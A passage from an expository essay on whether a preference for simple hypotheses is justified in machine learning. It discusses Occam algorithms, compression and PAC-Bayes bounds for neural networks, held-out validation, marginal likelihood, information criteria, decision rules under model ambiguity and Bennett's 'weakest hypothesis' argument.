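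Anselm Blumer and three colleagues connected this kind of bound to William of Ockham in 1987, when they defined an Occam algorithm. Their motive was practical, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, explain. For some kinds of hypothesis, finding the shortest one that fits is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An Occam algorithm only has to find one that is fairly short. Given m examples labelled by an unknown target f with a description of ℓ bits, it must quickly return a hypothesis that fits them and satisfies

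|h| ≤ ℓᶜ × m^α, with c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1.

The condition α < 1 lets the hypothesis grow with the data, but more slowly, so the error bound shrinks towards zero. For example, if the target takes 100 bits, c is 1 and α is 1/2, then with 10,000 examples the algorithm may return a hypothesis of up to 10,000 bits, and the bound is 69%. With a million examples it may return up to 100,000 bits, and the bound is 7%. Memorising the answers doesn't meet the condition, because listing them all takes a number of bits proportional to m.

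Daniel Herrmann argued in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) that none of this supports simplicity. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, the argument starts from the fact that the proof uses only the number of hypotheses the algorithm considers, C. The target isn't known in advance, so it may not be among the C shortest hypotheses. Herrmann infers that the method needs a hidden assumption of similarity, namely that even if the target is missing from the list, some hypothesis on it is close enough to the target to fit the sample. If any list of C hypotheses has this property, an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the C longest would learn from the same number of examples as one that considers only the C shortest.

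Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that an Occam algorithm does not need the similarity assumption, because its length limit is never below ℓ and so the target is always on its list. They also doubt that the anti-Occam algorithm makes sense in general. One hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions, so there may be no longest ones to pick. An anti-Occam learner could guarantee that its list includes a complex target by considering every hypothesis above some length, but the list would then be far too big. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to one bit, and almost all of them have long descriptions, so the number of examples needed would grow roughly as 2ⁿ.

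Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply but thinks that anti-Occam algorithms are well defined once someone fixes a way of writing hypotheses. They depend on that choice, as Occam algorithms do.

Despite their criticisms, Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept Herrmann's conclusion that Occam algorithms give no reason to believe simpler hypotheses. They defend the algorithms as a convenient way to search. Length starts at zero and every hypothesis has a finite length, so a learner who keeps raising the limit on length will eventually reach the target without knowing anything about it. They acknowledge that other quantities with a lowest value could also work. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved in 1990 that, for many classes of hypotheses, an Occam algorithm exists whenever any efficient learner does. But their proof doesn't show that the Occam algorithm needs fewer examples than other learners.

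A learner needs an ordering of hypotheses, fixed in advance, that places a good one early. Ordering by length does this when a good hypothesis happens to be short in the chosen language.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no ordering of hypotheses leads to good predictions for every target. In the experiment with strings of seven bits, a learner that saw 64 labels and picked at random among the functions that fit them did no better than chance. Averaged over all possible targets, picking the shortest or the longest function that fits also does no better than chance. A second version of the theorem shows that for every learning algorithm, there is some source of data on which it probably does badly.

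This is consistent with the error bound, because the bound applies only when a short hypothesis fits the data. At most 2⁴⁴ hypotheses have codewords of 44 bits or fewer. If every function is equally likely to be the target, the chance that at least one of them fits all 64 labels is at most 2⁴⁴/2⁶⁴, or about one in a million. Learners would therefore almost never find a short hypothesis that fits, and the bound would almost never apply.

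The theorem implies that a preference for short hypotheses can't help equally with all targets, so anyone who expects it to help must assume something about which targets come up. But it does not imply that the preference is useless for the problems people actually have. Treating all functions as equally likely is a strong assumption, since almost all of them have no pattern. Wilson argues that real data are nothing like this, and that both real data and neural networks tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the important question is then why the data we care about are so simple.

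Classical theory can still provide another kind of general guarantee. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, it can show that a method will come close to the best hypothesis in whatever class the user supplies, but the user has to supply a class that contains a good one.

### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues use this classical guarantee to criticise the popular explanation of why networks that interpolate their data predict well. Their argument runs as follows:

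1. Classical theorems connect generalisation to the capacity of a class of models, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. Training error is a reliable guide to true error for the whole class if and only if its capacity is finite, and it is more reliable when the capacity is lower.
2. Capacity belongs to the class and not to its members. A small class made up entirely of long, complicated models has the same guarantee as a small class of short ones. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but as a class they have infinite capacity.
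3. Interpolating networks don't meet the classical conditions. Their class is not simple, and they do not give up fit in exchange for simplicity.
4. The new explanations therefore appeal to a preference for individual models that are simple, in the sense of having small weights, a smooth shape or a short program.
5. How simple an individual model is depends on the language used to describe it, and there is no known theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation as the classical theorems do for classes.
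6. So calling the preference "Occam's razor" makes it look like an established principle, when it is really a substantive assumption about which models are good.

The argument leaves open whether the assumption is true. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to defend it, without endorsing any: the world may be simple, people may introduce simple patterns when they collect and organise data, or the assumption may hold only in certain domains.

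The fifth step is the doubtful one, because the bound at the start of this section is a theorem about individual hypotheses. Wilson uses a bound of this kind to argue that interpolating networks never required a new theory of generalisation. The bound's prior gives a network h a weight of about 2^(−K(h|A)), where A stands for the architecture and anything else that does not depend on the data. Nobody can compute K, but the size of a compressed file is an upper limit on it. To apply the bound, one trains a network by any method, measures its training error, compresses it, and puts the file size into the formula. The result is valid even if the training method does not favour simple networks, but it will then probably be too loose to be useful.

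### Compression bounds for real networks

It is difficult to make the file small enough. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures, so a network that fits them all has a limit below 100% on its error rate only if it compresses to less than about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes. A network with a million parameters, stored at the usual 32 bits each, takes 4 megabytes.

The formula does account well for the experiment with random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the training pictures, so under any code fixed in advance, a network that matches a random labelling almost certainly takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe. The bound on its error rate is then well over 100%, as it should be for a network that has only memorised. So the bound, unlike classical capacity, can distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has not, even though both belong to the same huge class.

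Most work on large networks uses a more general form called a PAC-Bayes bound. The learner starts with a prior P over hypotheses and ends with a distribution Q. The bound replaces |h| ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q is a single hypothesis, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is the code length again. If many settings of the weights work equally well, Q can cover all of them, and the divergence is smaller because there is no need to specify which one to use.

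*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first useful bounds for modern image networks by compressing them with standard tools. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) recounts how later work added the universal prior and better compression. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained only a small set of numbers w and computed all the network's weights from them:

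weights = θ₀ + Pw.

Here P is a fixed random matrix and θ₀ is the random starting point. Neither depends on the data, so only w has to go in the file. Lotfi and colleagues then rounded w to a few values and encoded the common values with fewer bits. These are the resulting upper limits on the true error:

| Data set | Error from guessing | 2018 bound | Lotfi and colleagues, prior independent of the data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fitted to part of the data |
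| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The figures in the last column are impressive but provide little evidence about simplicity. Lotfi and colleagues got them by training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on that network, and computing the bound on the rest. They found that testing this first network directly on the remaining data gave an equally good guarantee, so the bound was essentially a held-out score, to which the short description added almost nothing. Wilson cites the 16.6% figure to show how tight these bounds can be, but the figure that tests the case for simplicity is 58.2%. That is clearly better than guessing, though far from the 14% test error of the best network in Zhang and colleagues'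 main comparison.

Better codes have since improved the bounds for language models. A file of parameters grows with the size of the network, however little the network has learned, so Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training process instead. A student model generates random training examples, a teacher model accepts one of them, and the code records only which one. The student can then be recovered by replaying the training from the code, the starting model and the random seed. The code needs almost no information when the student's predictions already match the teacher's. For language models trained with the usual balance of model size and data, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter and gives the best guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters. Among models with equal loss, the larger ones had shorter codes.

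*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, in one family of networks that turn strings into strings, those with a small weight norm have short codes, however many parameters they have. The paper uses this result to derive an error bound, including a version for networks that fit their data perfectly.

### How far the bounds answer the objection

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the compression bounds in a footnote. They reply that these bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the link to good prediction depends on an assumption about the problem. They also suggest that Wilson's bound may be a form of regularisation, since minimising it means trading fit for simplicity.

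The first reply is correct, but it also applies to the classical theorems. A class of N models is equivalent to a code that gives each model log₂ N bits, and its guarantee is useful only if one of those models fits the data. In both cases, someone commits to a preference in advance, and the theorem gives a strong guarantee if that preference turns out to suit the data. So the fifth step is too strong if it means that no theorem connects an individual model's description length to generalisation.

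The rest of their argument holds. The theorem applies to every code, so it can't explain why file size, weight norm or program length should be the right measure of simplicity. Its guarantee is stronger when the description is short relative to whatever was fixed beforehand, which can be a great deal. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), the fixed decoder contains an entire language model, and only a small add-on to it counts toward the description length. The bounds establish that some trained networks are compressible and therefore predict reasonably well. Explaining why training on real data produces compressible networks requires facts about the data and the training method.

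### Does compression imply generalisation?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, propose a measure of description length that doesn't require compressing the finished network. They divide the training data into blocks and train on a growing set of them. Before adding each block, they record the network's loss on it, which is the number of bits needed to encode the block's labels using the network's current predictions. The prequential regret is the sum of these losses minus the finished network's loss on the whole training set. The idea is that someone could reconstruct both the labels and the network from the full sequence of encoded labels, so subtracting the bits needed for the labels alone should leave the description length of the network.

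They prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights. The proof needs a condition on how training maps labels to weights, which they acknowledge nobody can check directly for real networks. They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR10 with different depths, batch sizes and weight decay. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between test and training error. An earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data correlated at only 0.08 with it. Results for 99 networks on CIFAR100 were similar, apart from three networks that barely fit their training data.

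The correlation is strong, but it isn't good evidence that compression is the cause. Each block's loss comes from a network that has not yet trained on that block, so the regret is a running total of losses on unseen data minus a training loss. The quantity it predicts is also a gap between performance on unseen data and performance on training data, so we should expect the two to be closely related. Qiu and colleagues had already called this kind of subtraction a non-rigorous estimate of model size, because it does not provide a way to encode and decode the model.

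Yang and colleagues also derive an error guarantee from the regret, but for interpolating networks, which make no training errors, it allows every test prediction to be wrong, however small the regret is. The guarantee concerns m training examples and n test examples split at random, and it excludes only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. If an interpolating network gets all n test examples wrong, the relevant probability is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The threshold is this probability multiplied by a number smaller than 1, so the outcome is never excluded. Their version for randomised training has the same problem.

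### Fewer changes of mind

In a series of papers in the 2000s, the philosopher Kevin Kelly argued that someone who prefers simple theories will reach the truth with fewer changes of mind in the worst case. Kelly does not claim that simple theories are more probable or predict better.

Suppose physicists want to know how many kinds of particle exist. A new kind may take any amount of time to appear, but discoveries are never retracted. One physicist always answers with the number of kinds seen so far. If there are three kinds, this physicist changes answer at most three times, from zero to one, two and then three. A second physicist answers "one" before seeing any. If none appears for long enough, the second physicist must switch to "zero", or would never reach the truth in a world with no particles. The first kind may appear just after that switch, and the other two later, which makes four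 changes. The same argument works for any number of kinds, so guessing more kinds than have been seen adds a change of answer in the worst case.

This argument needs no prior and no assumption that the world is simple. But it doesn't show whether today's answer is correct, and a physicist who guessed "three" at the start and stuck to it would have done better than either. It also holds only if later data can always replace a simple answer with a more complex one, while no finite amount of data can rule out the complex one.

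Description length often lacks this structure. Whichever label abab has, it decides between Rules A and C. Neither rule can keep fitting the data indefinitely if the other is true, so Kelly's argument gives no reason to start with the shorter one.

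## Choosing by performance on held-out data

A label for abab would settle the choice between Rules A and C. Researchers get such labels without going back to the teacher by holding out some of the labeled examples they already have. Models that fit the training data equally well often perform clearly differently on the held-out examples, as Zhang and colleagues' four networks did.

### One score and its margin of error

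The LessWrong post *cross validation vs bayesian model comparison* describes the usual procedure:

1. Set aside a random part of the data, often 20%.
2. Fit every candidate to the other 80%.
3. Run each fitted model on the part set aside, and keep the one that does best.

The share of held-out examples that a model h gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of its true error E(h), because those examples had no influence on h. The estimate still depends on which examples happened to be in the held-out part. If a model's true accuracy is a, the standard error of its score on m examples is

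√(a(1 − a) / m).

If a model classifies 90% of 1,000 held-out examples correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 0.95 percentage points, so its true accuracy probably lies between 88% and 92%. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

The margin is wider when one set of examples is used to compare several models. With probability at least 1 − δ, all k models have a true error within

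√(ln(2k/δ) / (2m))

of their held-out error. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 4.3 points for a single model and 6.4 points for 100 models. (The figure for one model is larger than two standard errors because the formula holds for any accuracy.) The winner's score is also biased upwards. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 92.4% on 1,000 examples by luck.

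The term ln k measures description length. Naming one of k models takes log₂ k bits, and putting that length into the error bound for short hypotheses gives almost the same formula, except for an extra 2 that covers errors in both directions. The description is very short in held-out testing because the list of candidates can include already trained models. Naming one of 100 networks takes 6.6 bits, even if each network fills 4 megabytes. A single candidate takes no bits to name, and 10,000 held-out pictures give its accuracy to within 1.4 points.

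As with any code, the researcher has to fix the list of models before seeing the data used to test it. A researcher who reads the scores, designs a new model in response and tests it on the same examples breaks this condition, and k must then count more than the models actually tried. The usual remedy is to keep a third set of examples that nobody looks at until the choice is final.

### Cross-validation

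Setting aside 20% of a small data set leaves less data for training and gives a noisy score. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five equal parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the five scores. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, with a single example in each part. The result can depend on how the data were split, so *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) suggests repeating the procedure with several splits and averaging.

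Each round trains a new model, so the average estimates how well the training method does with slightly less data than is available. It doesn't estimate the error of the model the user finally keeps. The rounds also share most of their training data, so the five scores are not independent and the simple formula for the standard error no longer holds exactly.

Rule B accepts exactly the strings that the teacher marked as accepted, so it fits all eight examples. In leave-one-out testing, the method that produced it gets the five rejected strings right but fails on ab, aabb and aaabbb, because each is missing from the list of accepted strings when it is tested. The method scores 5 out of 8. Rules A and C would both score 8 out of 8 if someone had written them down before seeing any strings. Cross-validation can therefore detect memorisation, but it can't choose between fixed rules that agree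 on every available example.

### Compression as a running test

The minimum description length principle can judge models by performance, because one way to compute a description length is through a series of held-out tests. This method is called prequential (predictive sequential) coding, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the statistician Philip Dawid with developing it in 1984.

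Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and the same untrained model, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. The sender encodes the first label using the model's prediction, which takes −log₂ p bits if the model gave that label probability p. Both then train their copies on the first example, so the copies stay identical. The sender encodes the second label with the updated model, and so on. The total length is

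L = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier examples).

Every term is the log loss on an example that the model has not yet seen, so the code is short exactly when the model predicts new data well. The sender never transmits the model's parameters, but the receiver still ends up with the trained model. As Yang and colleagues point out, every bit of the message encodes a label, so connecting the message's length to the model's length requires a proof.

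For a small example, take eight labels, each 0 or 1, and two models. The fixed model always gives both labels a probability of 1/2, so it needs 8 bits whatever happens. The adaptive model starts at 1/2 and then gives the label 1 a probability of

(number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of labels so far + 2).

If all eight labels are 1, the adaptive model's predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. They multiply to 1/9, so the code takes only 3.2 bits. If the labels alternate, the product is 1/630 and the code takes 9.3 bits. In that case the two models fit equally well in hindsight, since the best setting of the adaptive model is also 1/2. The fixed model's code is still 1.3 bits shorter, because the adaptive model made worse predictions along the way, such as giving the second label a probability of only 1/3. Code length therefore favors the simpler model here without an added preference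 for simplicity.

The prequential regret is the length of such a code minus the loss that remains at the end of training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the learning curve, which plots loss against the number of examples seen, and the curve's final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that this estimate of the model's own length is small both for simple data, where the loss drops quickly, and for random data, where the loss never drops. This holds when the model sees each example once. If a network instead trains on random labels for CIFAR10's 50,000 training images until it has memorised them, the final training loss falls to zero and the estimate is at least the number of bits needed to write out the labels.

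A prequential code gives every stage of learning equal weight, but a user usually cares only about the finished model. Suppose model X needs 2 bits per label for the first 1,000 labels and 0.1 bits per label after that, while model Y needs 0.5 bits per label throughout. X is the better predictor from label 1,001 onwards, but its total code stays longer than Y's until label 4,750.

### The Bayesian marginal likelihood

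Bayesian statisticians compare models by the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gave to the data before seeing any of them. For a model M with parameters w, it is the average of the data's probability over the prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw.

By the rules of probability, this is also a product of predictions, each of which uses only the earlier data:

p(D | M) = p(D₁ | M) × p(D₂ | D₁, M) × p(D₃ | D₁, D₂, M) × …

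So −log₂ of the marginal likelihood is a prequential code length. For example, the adaptive model for eight labels follows from Bayes' rule if every value of θ, the probability of a 1, is equally likely beforehand. The marginal likelihood is then the integral of θ⁸ from 0 to 1, which is 1/9 and equals the product of the model's predictions.

The marginal likelihood can separate hypotheses that all agree with the data. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers tried to explain its irregularities by an undiscovered planet, debris or a change to Newton's law. Those explanations could have accommodated many other orbits, so they gave the actual one a low probability. General relativity allowed hardly any other orbit, so its marginal likelihood is much higher. The marginal likelihood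 can't separate Rules A and C, though, because each predicts every label with certainty and so gives the eight labels a probability of 1.

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved an exact link to held-out testing. Let S(p) be the average log probability of a held-out example when p of the n examples are held out, taken over every possible choice of the p examples. Then

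log p(D | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

The last term, S(n), holds out all the data, so it scores predictions made without any training. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it a bit odd to use validation sets as large as the whole data set. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

These early terms depend heavily on the prior. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a straight line with noise and compared a constant, a line and a parabola. They varied only how large the models expected their slope and curvature coefficients to be. The table gives log scores, so higher is better:

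| Prior variance of the coefficients | Constant | Line (true) | Parabola |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| 10,000, scored only with at least half the data for training | −153.21 | −149.68 | −150.08 |

With a variance of 1, the marginal likelihood favours the line over the constant by about 13 to 1. With a variance of 10,000, which someone might choose in order to assume as little as possible, it favours the constant by about 7 to 1. In the last row, which leaves out the predictions made from small training sets, the line again does better.

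Lotfi and colleagues showed that the same effect can give the worse predictor a higher marginal likelihood. They drew 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, and compared a model with nine frequencies to one with three. The larger model predicted new points better once it was fitted to about 50 points. But with all 100, the smaller model had a log marginal likelihood of 53.8, against 28.9 for the larger one, and its marginal likelihood would have stayed higher until there were 297 points. Giving the larger model a prior under which high frequencies were likely to be weaker solved the problem, so the number of frequencies was not itself the cause.

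They found a more serious failure among 25 image networks trained on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. When the prior strongly favoured small weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test images. As the prior weakened, the correlation turned negative, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. Nobody can compute the marginal likelihood of a large network exactly, and the approximation they used penalises parameters heavily, so the approximation may explain part of this failure. They proposed a conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms. It favoured the larger wave model and correlated positively with the networks' test accuracy under both strong and weak priors.

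Andreas Kirsch replied in *On Bayesian Model Selection* (ICLR Blogposts) that an ordinary held-out loss does even better than the conditional marginal likelihood. Kirsch had found that the network experiments in the first version of Lotfi and colleagues' paper computed this loss by mistake, and they corrected the error in the second version. In the corrected results, the held-out loss tracked final performance more closely than the conditional marginal likelihood did. Kirsch also ran a small regression experiment with three priors, in which the conditional marginal likelihood, with half the data held back, identified the best model only after four-fifths of the data were available. Kirsch concludes that no criterion is reliable in every case, but recommends held-out loss for a model that will stop learning once in use, and the conditional marginal likelihood for one that will keep learning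 from a sequence.

### What AIC and BIC estimate

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria need no held-out data. For a family of models with d adjustable parameters, n data points and a best-fitting member that gives the data a likelihood of L, they are

AIC = ln L − d,

BIC = ln L − (d/2) ln n.

Statisticians often multiply both AIC and BIC scores by −2 and look for the lowest value. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, explains that the two formulas estimate different quantities. AIC estimates predictive accuracy, meaning how well the best-fitting member of the family will predict new data. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, meaning how well the members of the family fit the existing data on average. If the families are equally probable before the data are considered, the one with the highest average is the most probable afterwards.

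BIC's penalty is also a code length. According to *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), suitable codes for a regular family with d parameters need about (d/2) log₂ n bits more than the best-fitting member alone. For the eight alternating labels and one parameter, this is 1.5 bits, close to the actual 1.3.

The difference in aims matters when an extra parameter's true value is zero. With plenty of data, AIC will still include the parameter about 16% of the time, however large n is, because random noise raises ln L by more than 1 that often. BIC requires a rise of 3.45 when n is 1,000, and makes the mistake less than 1% of the time. AIC's error rate is a serious defect for someone who wants to know whether the parameter is really zero, but it matters much less for prediction, since the fitted value will usually be close to zero anyway. Sober adds that BIC could still be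 a good guide to prediction, even though the statistician Gideon Schwarz derived it in 1978 to estimate average fit.

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to defend simplicity solely as a way to reduce overfitting, without assuming that nature is simple. Data contain noise, and the best-fitting curve in a family matches some of it, so the curve fits the old data better than it will predict new data. Akaike proved that, under certain conditions, the difference in log-likelihood averages d, the number of parameters in the family. If two families fit equally well, the one with fewer parameters should therefore predict better.

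This defence covers fewer cases than it seems to.

 

The argument concerns families with adjustable parameters, and Rules A, B and C have none, so they get the same AIC score. It also requires many more data points than parameters, a condition large networks don't meet. Zhang and colleagues' four networks all fit their training pictures perfectly, so the one with the fewest parameters would have the best AIC and BIC scores. That network, which has one hidden layer, had the lowest test accuracy of the four. Sober accepts that the argument gives no reason to choose between theories that make the same predictions.

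Counting parameters can also mislead in small models. Myung, Pitt and colleagues (2000), in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, compare y = θx with y = x^θ. Each has one parameter, but they are unlikely to be equally good at fitting arbitrary data. The version of MDL that they recommend minimises

−ln L + (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ.

Here I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how quickly the model's predictions change as its parameters change. The integral roughly counts the distinguishable predictions the model can make, so a more flexible formula gets a larger penalty than a less flexible one, even if both have the same number of parameters.

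### When held-out scores tie as well

Held-out scores often tie because there are too few examples. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of inputs and their true accuracies differ by one point. On 1,000 examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is also about one point, so the worse model will often score higher. The difference reaches two standard errors at about 4,000 examples.

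More held-out examples don't always help. Rules A and B agree on every string of up to seven letters but disagree about aaaabbbb. If the source never produces a string longer than seven letters, they will stay tied on any amount of held-out data from it. Economists call this an identification problem, and distinguish it from statistical imprecision, which disappears as a sample grows (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*). Only a different kind of data, or an assumption, can solve it.

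Held-out performance does not always determine how a model behaves on other data. In machine learning this problem is called underspecification, a name that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google made popular in 2020. They retrained standard models, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data but differed much more on tests such as classifying deliberately corrupted photographs.

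In statistics, a Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within some small margin of the best. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Two models in the set that are each right on 90% of inputs may agree on every input or disagree on as many as 20% of them. Measuring this disagreement requires no labels, so it is an easy way to check how much the choice between the models matters.

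Climate scientists face a tie of this kind. Manski reports that several dozen groups run their own climate models, which share the same basic physics but differ in which processes they include and how they approximate them. Comparing the models with records of the past climate has not identified a best one, and no one has shown that a model that matches those records well will also predict the future climate well.

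Researchers usually average the models' projections. They defend this by pointing out that the average prediction is more accurate than the models are on average, but Manski notes that this follows from algebra. If two models predict warming of 2 and 4 degrees and actual warming is 5 degrees, their squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. The average prediction, 3 degrees, has a squared error of 4. This is lower than the models' mean squared error, as it always is when the models disagree, but much higher than the better model's squared error of 1.

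### Choosing a decision instead of a model

Manski questions the need to pick one model in such cases. People usually want a model to help them make a decision, and they can look for a decision that does reasonably well under every credible model that fits the data. The method needs a set of possible actions c, a set of credible models s, and a number w(c, s) for how good the result of c is if s is true.

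The first step is to discard any action that another action matches under every model and beats under at least one. Several actions usually remain. Someone willing to assign probabilities to the models can choose the action with the best expected result. Manski describes two rules for people who are not:

- Maximin chooses the action whose worst result is best.
- Minimax regret looks at how far each action could fall short of the best action available under the same model, and chooses the action for which the largest shortfall is smallest.

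Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Suppose doctors must choose between monitoring patients and treating them aggressively. Across the credible models, survival ranges from 50% to 60% with monitoring and from 40% to 90% with treatment, and any combination of these rates is possible. Doctors using maximin would choose monitoring, because its worst-case survival rate is 50% instead of 40%. Doctors using minimax regret would choose treatment, because it could be at most 20 percentage points worse than monitoring (60 − 40), while monitoring could be 40 points worse than treatment (90 − 50).

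Under minimax regret, doctors who can divide the patients would treat two-thirds of them and monitor the rest. The shortfall is then at most 13.3 points either way, since a third of 40 equals two-thirds of 20. Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied the same rule to climate policy in 2021, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming under several models.

The approach works for the teacher's strings too. Rule A rejects abab and Rule C accepts it. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for asking the teacher, accepting and rejecting each have a maximum regret of 10, while asking has a maximum regret of 1. A user can therefore sensibly choose to ask without deciding which rule is simpler.

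Someone still has to decide which models are credible. If every rule that fits the eight strings counts, then every unlabelled string is accepted by some rules and rejected by others, and the method leads to the same recommendation for all of them. Manski acknowledges that the set of models is subjective and says that background knowledge should limit it. A scientist who knows how colour depends on light, and who assumes that physical properties are stable, can dismiss the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue. Limiting the set in this way is an inductive bias, but it requires less of the user than choosing a prior. The grammar prior favours Rule A over Rule C by a billion to one, and the regular-expression prior gives Rule A zero probability. Manski's method only requires the user to agree that both rules are possible.

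## Choosing the least specific hypothesis instead of the shortest

Someone who treats Rules A and C as both possible can put off choosing between them. If they need a single hypothesis, they can pick the one that leaves the most possibilities open, which the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett calls the weakest. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) gives two proofs that weakness is the best guide to generalisation, and reports an experiment in which the weakest hypotheses did better than the shortest. The paper summarises the idea as a razor: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

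Bennett distinguishes choosing the weakest hypothesis from applying Occam's razor, because description length depends on a hypothesis's form, meaning how someone writes it down, while weakness depends on its function, meaning what it permits. For example, "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out almost everything, while a long and complicated sentence may rule out nothing.

### Statements, completions and tasks

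Bennett's formalism starts with a set of possible states of the world. A fact is anything that is true in some states and false in others. (Bennett calls facts "declarative programs".) The other definitions build on these two:

- A vocabulary is a finite set of facts.
- A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true in the same state.
- A completion of a statement is any statement that contains all of its facts, and possibly more.
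- The extension of a statement h, written Z(h), is the set of its completions.
- The weakness of h is |Z(h)|, the number of its completions.
- The description length of h is |h|, the number of facts in it.

Adding a fact to a statement makes it longer and can only remove completions. So if one statement contains another, the shorter one is at least as weak. Choosing the shorter statement can conflict with choosing the weaker one only when neither statement contains the other.

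A task consists of a set S of situations, which are incomplete statements, and a set D of correct decisions, which are some of their completions. In chess, for example, a situation is a position on the board, and a correct decision is any sequence of moves from there that ends in a win for one particular player. A hypothesis is also a statement, and it fits the task if it permits exactly the correct decisions:

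Z(S) ∩ Z(h) = D,

where Z(S) contains every completion of every situation in S.

The training examples form a child task. Its parent task includes all of the child's situations and correct decisions, plus situations the learner has not seen. A hypothesis generalises if it fits both tasks.

To show that the shortest and the weakest hypothesis can differ, Bennett describes a small artificial world with eleven facts, each named by a letter. (The letters have nothing to do with the teacher's strings.) Only six complete statements are possible, and the learner knows two situations, {a, b} and {e, b}:

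| Complete statement | Known situation that it completes | Correct? | Contains z? | Contains both j and k? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abcdjkz | {a, b} | yes | yes | yes |
| ebgdjkz | {e, b} | yes | yes | yes |
| ebcdk | {e, b} | no | no | no |
| afcdj | none | unknown | no | no |
| afchjk | none | unknown | no | yes |
| efghjk | none | unknown | no | yes |

The hypotheses {z} and {j, k} both fit, because they permit the two correct decisions and exclude the wrong one. {z} is shorter, with one fact instead of two, but {j, k} is weaker, with four completions instead of two.

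### Bennett's two proofs

The first proof is meant to show that choosing the weakest hypothesis is sufficient to maximise the chance of generalising.

1. All hypotheses that fit the child task permit the same decisions in the known situations. They can differ only in the completions they permit outside Z(S).
2. A weaker hypothesis therefore permits more of these outside completions.
3. If there are n outside completions, there are 2ⁿ sets of them that could turn out to be correct in new situations. Bennett assumes that tasks are uniformly distributed and treats these sets as equally likely.
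4. A hypothesis that permits k of the n outside completions generalises, by Bennett's count, to 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ sets. Its chance of generalising is 2ᵏ/2ⁿ, which is highest for the weakest hypothesis.

In the artificial world, n is 3. {z} permits none of the three outside completions, so its chance is 1/8. {j, k} permits two of them, so its chance is 4/8, or 1/2.

The second proof is meant to show that choosing the weakest hypothesis is also necessary. A hypothesis generalises to the parent task only if it permits all of the parent's correct decisions, so it needs at least as many completions as the parent has correct decisions. The learner doesn't know that number, and the weakest hypothesis is the most likely to have enough completions. Bennett concludes that the learner must choose it.

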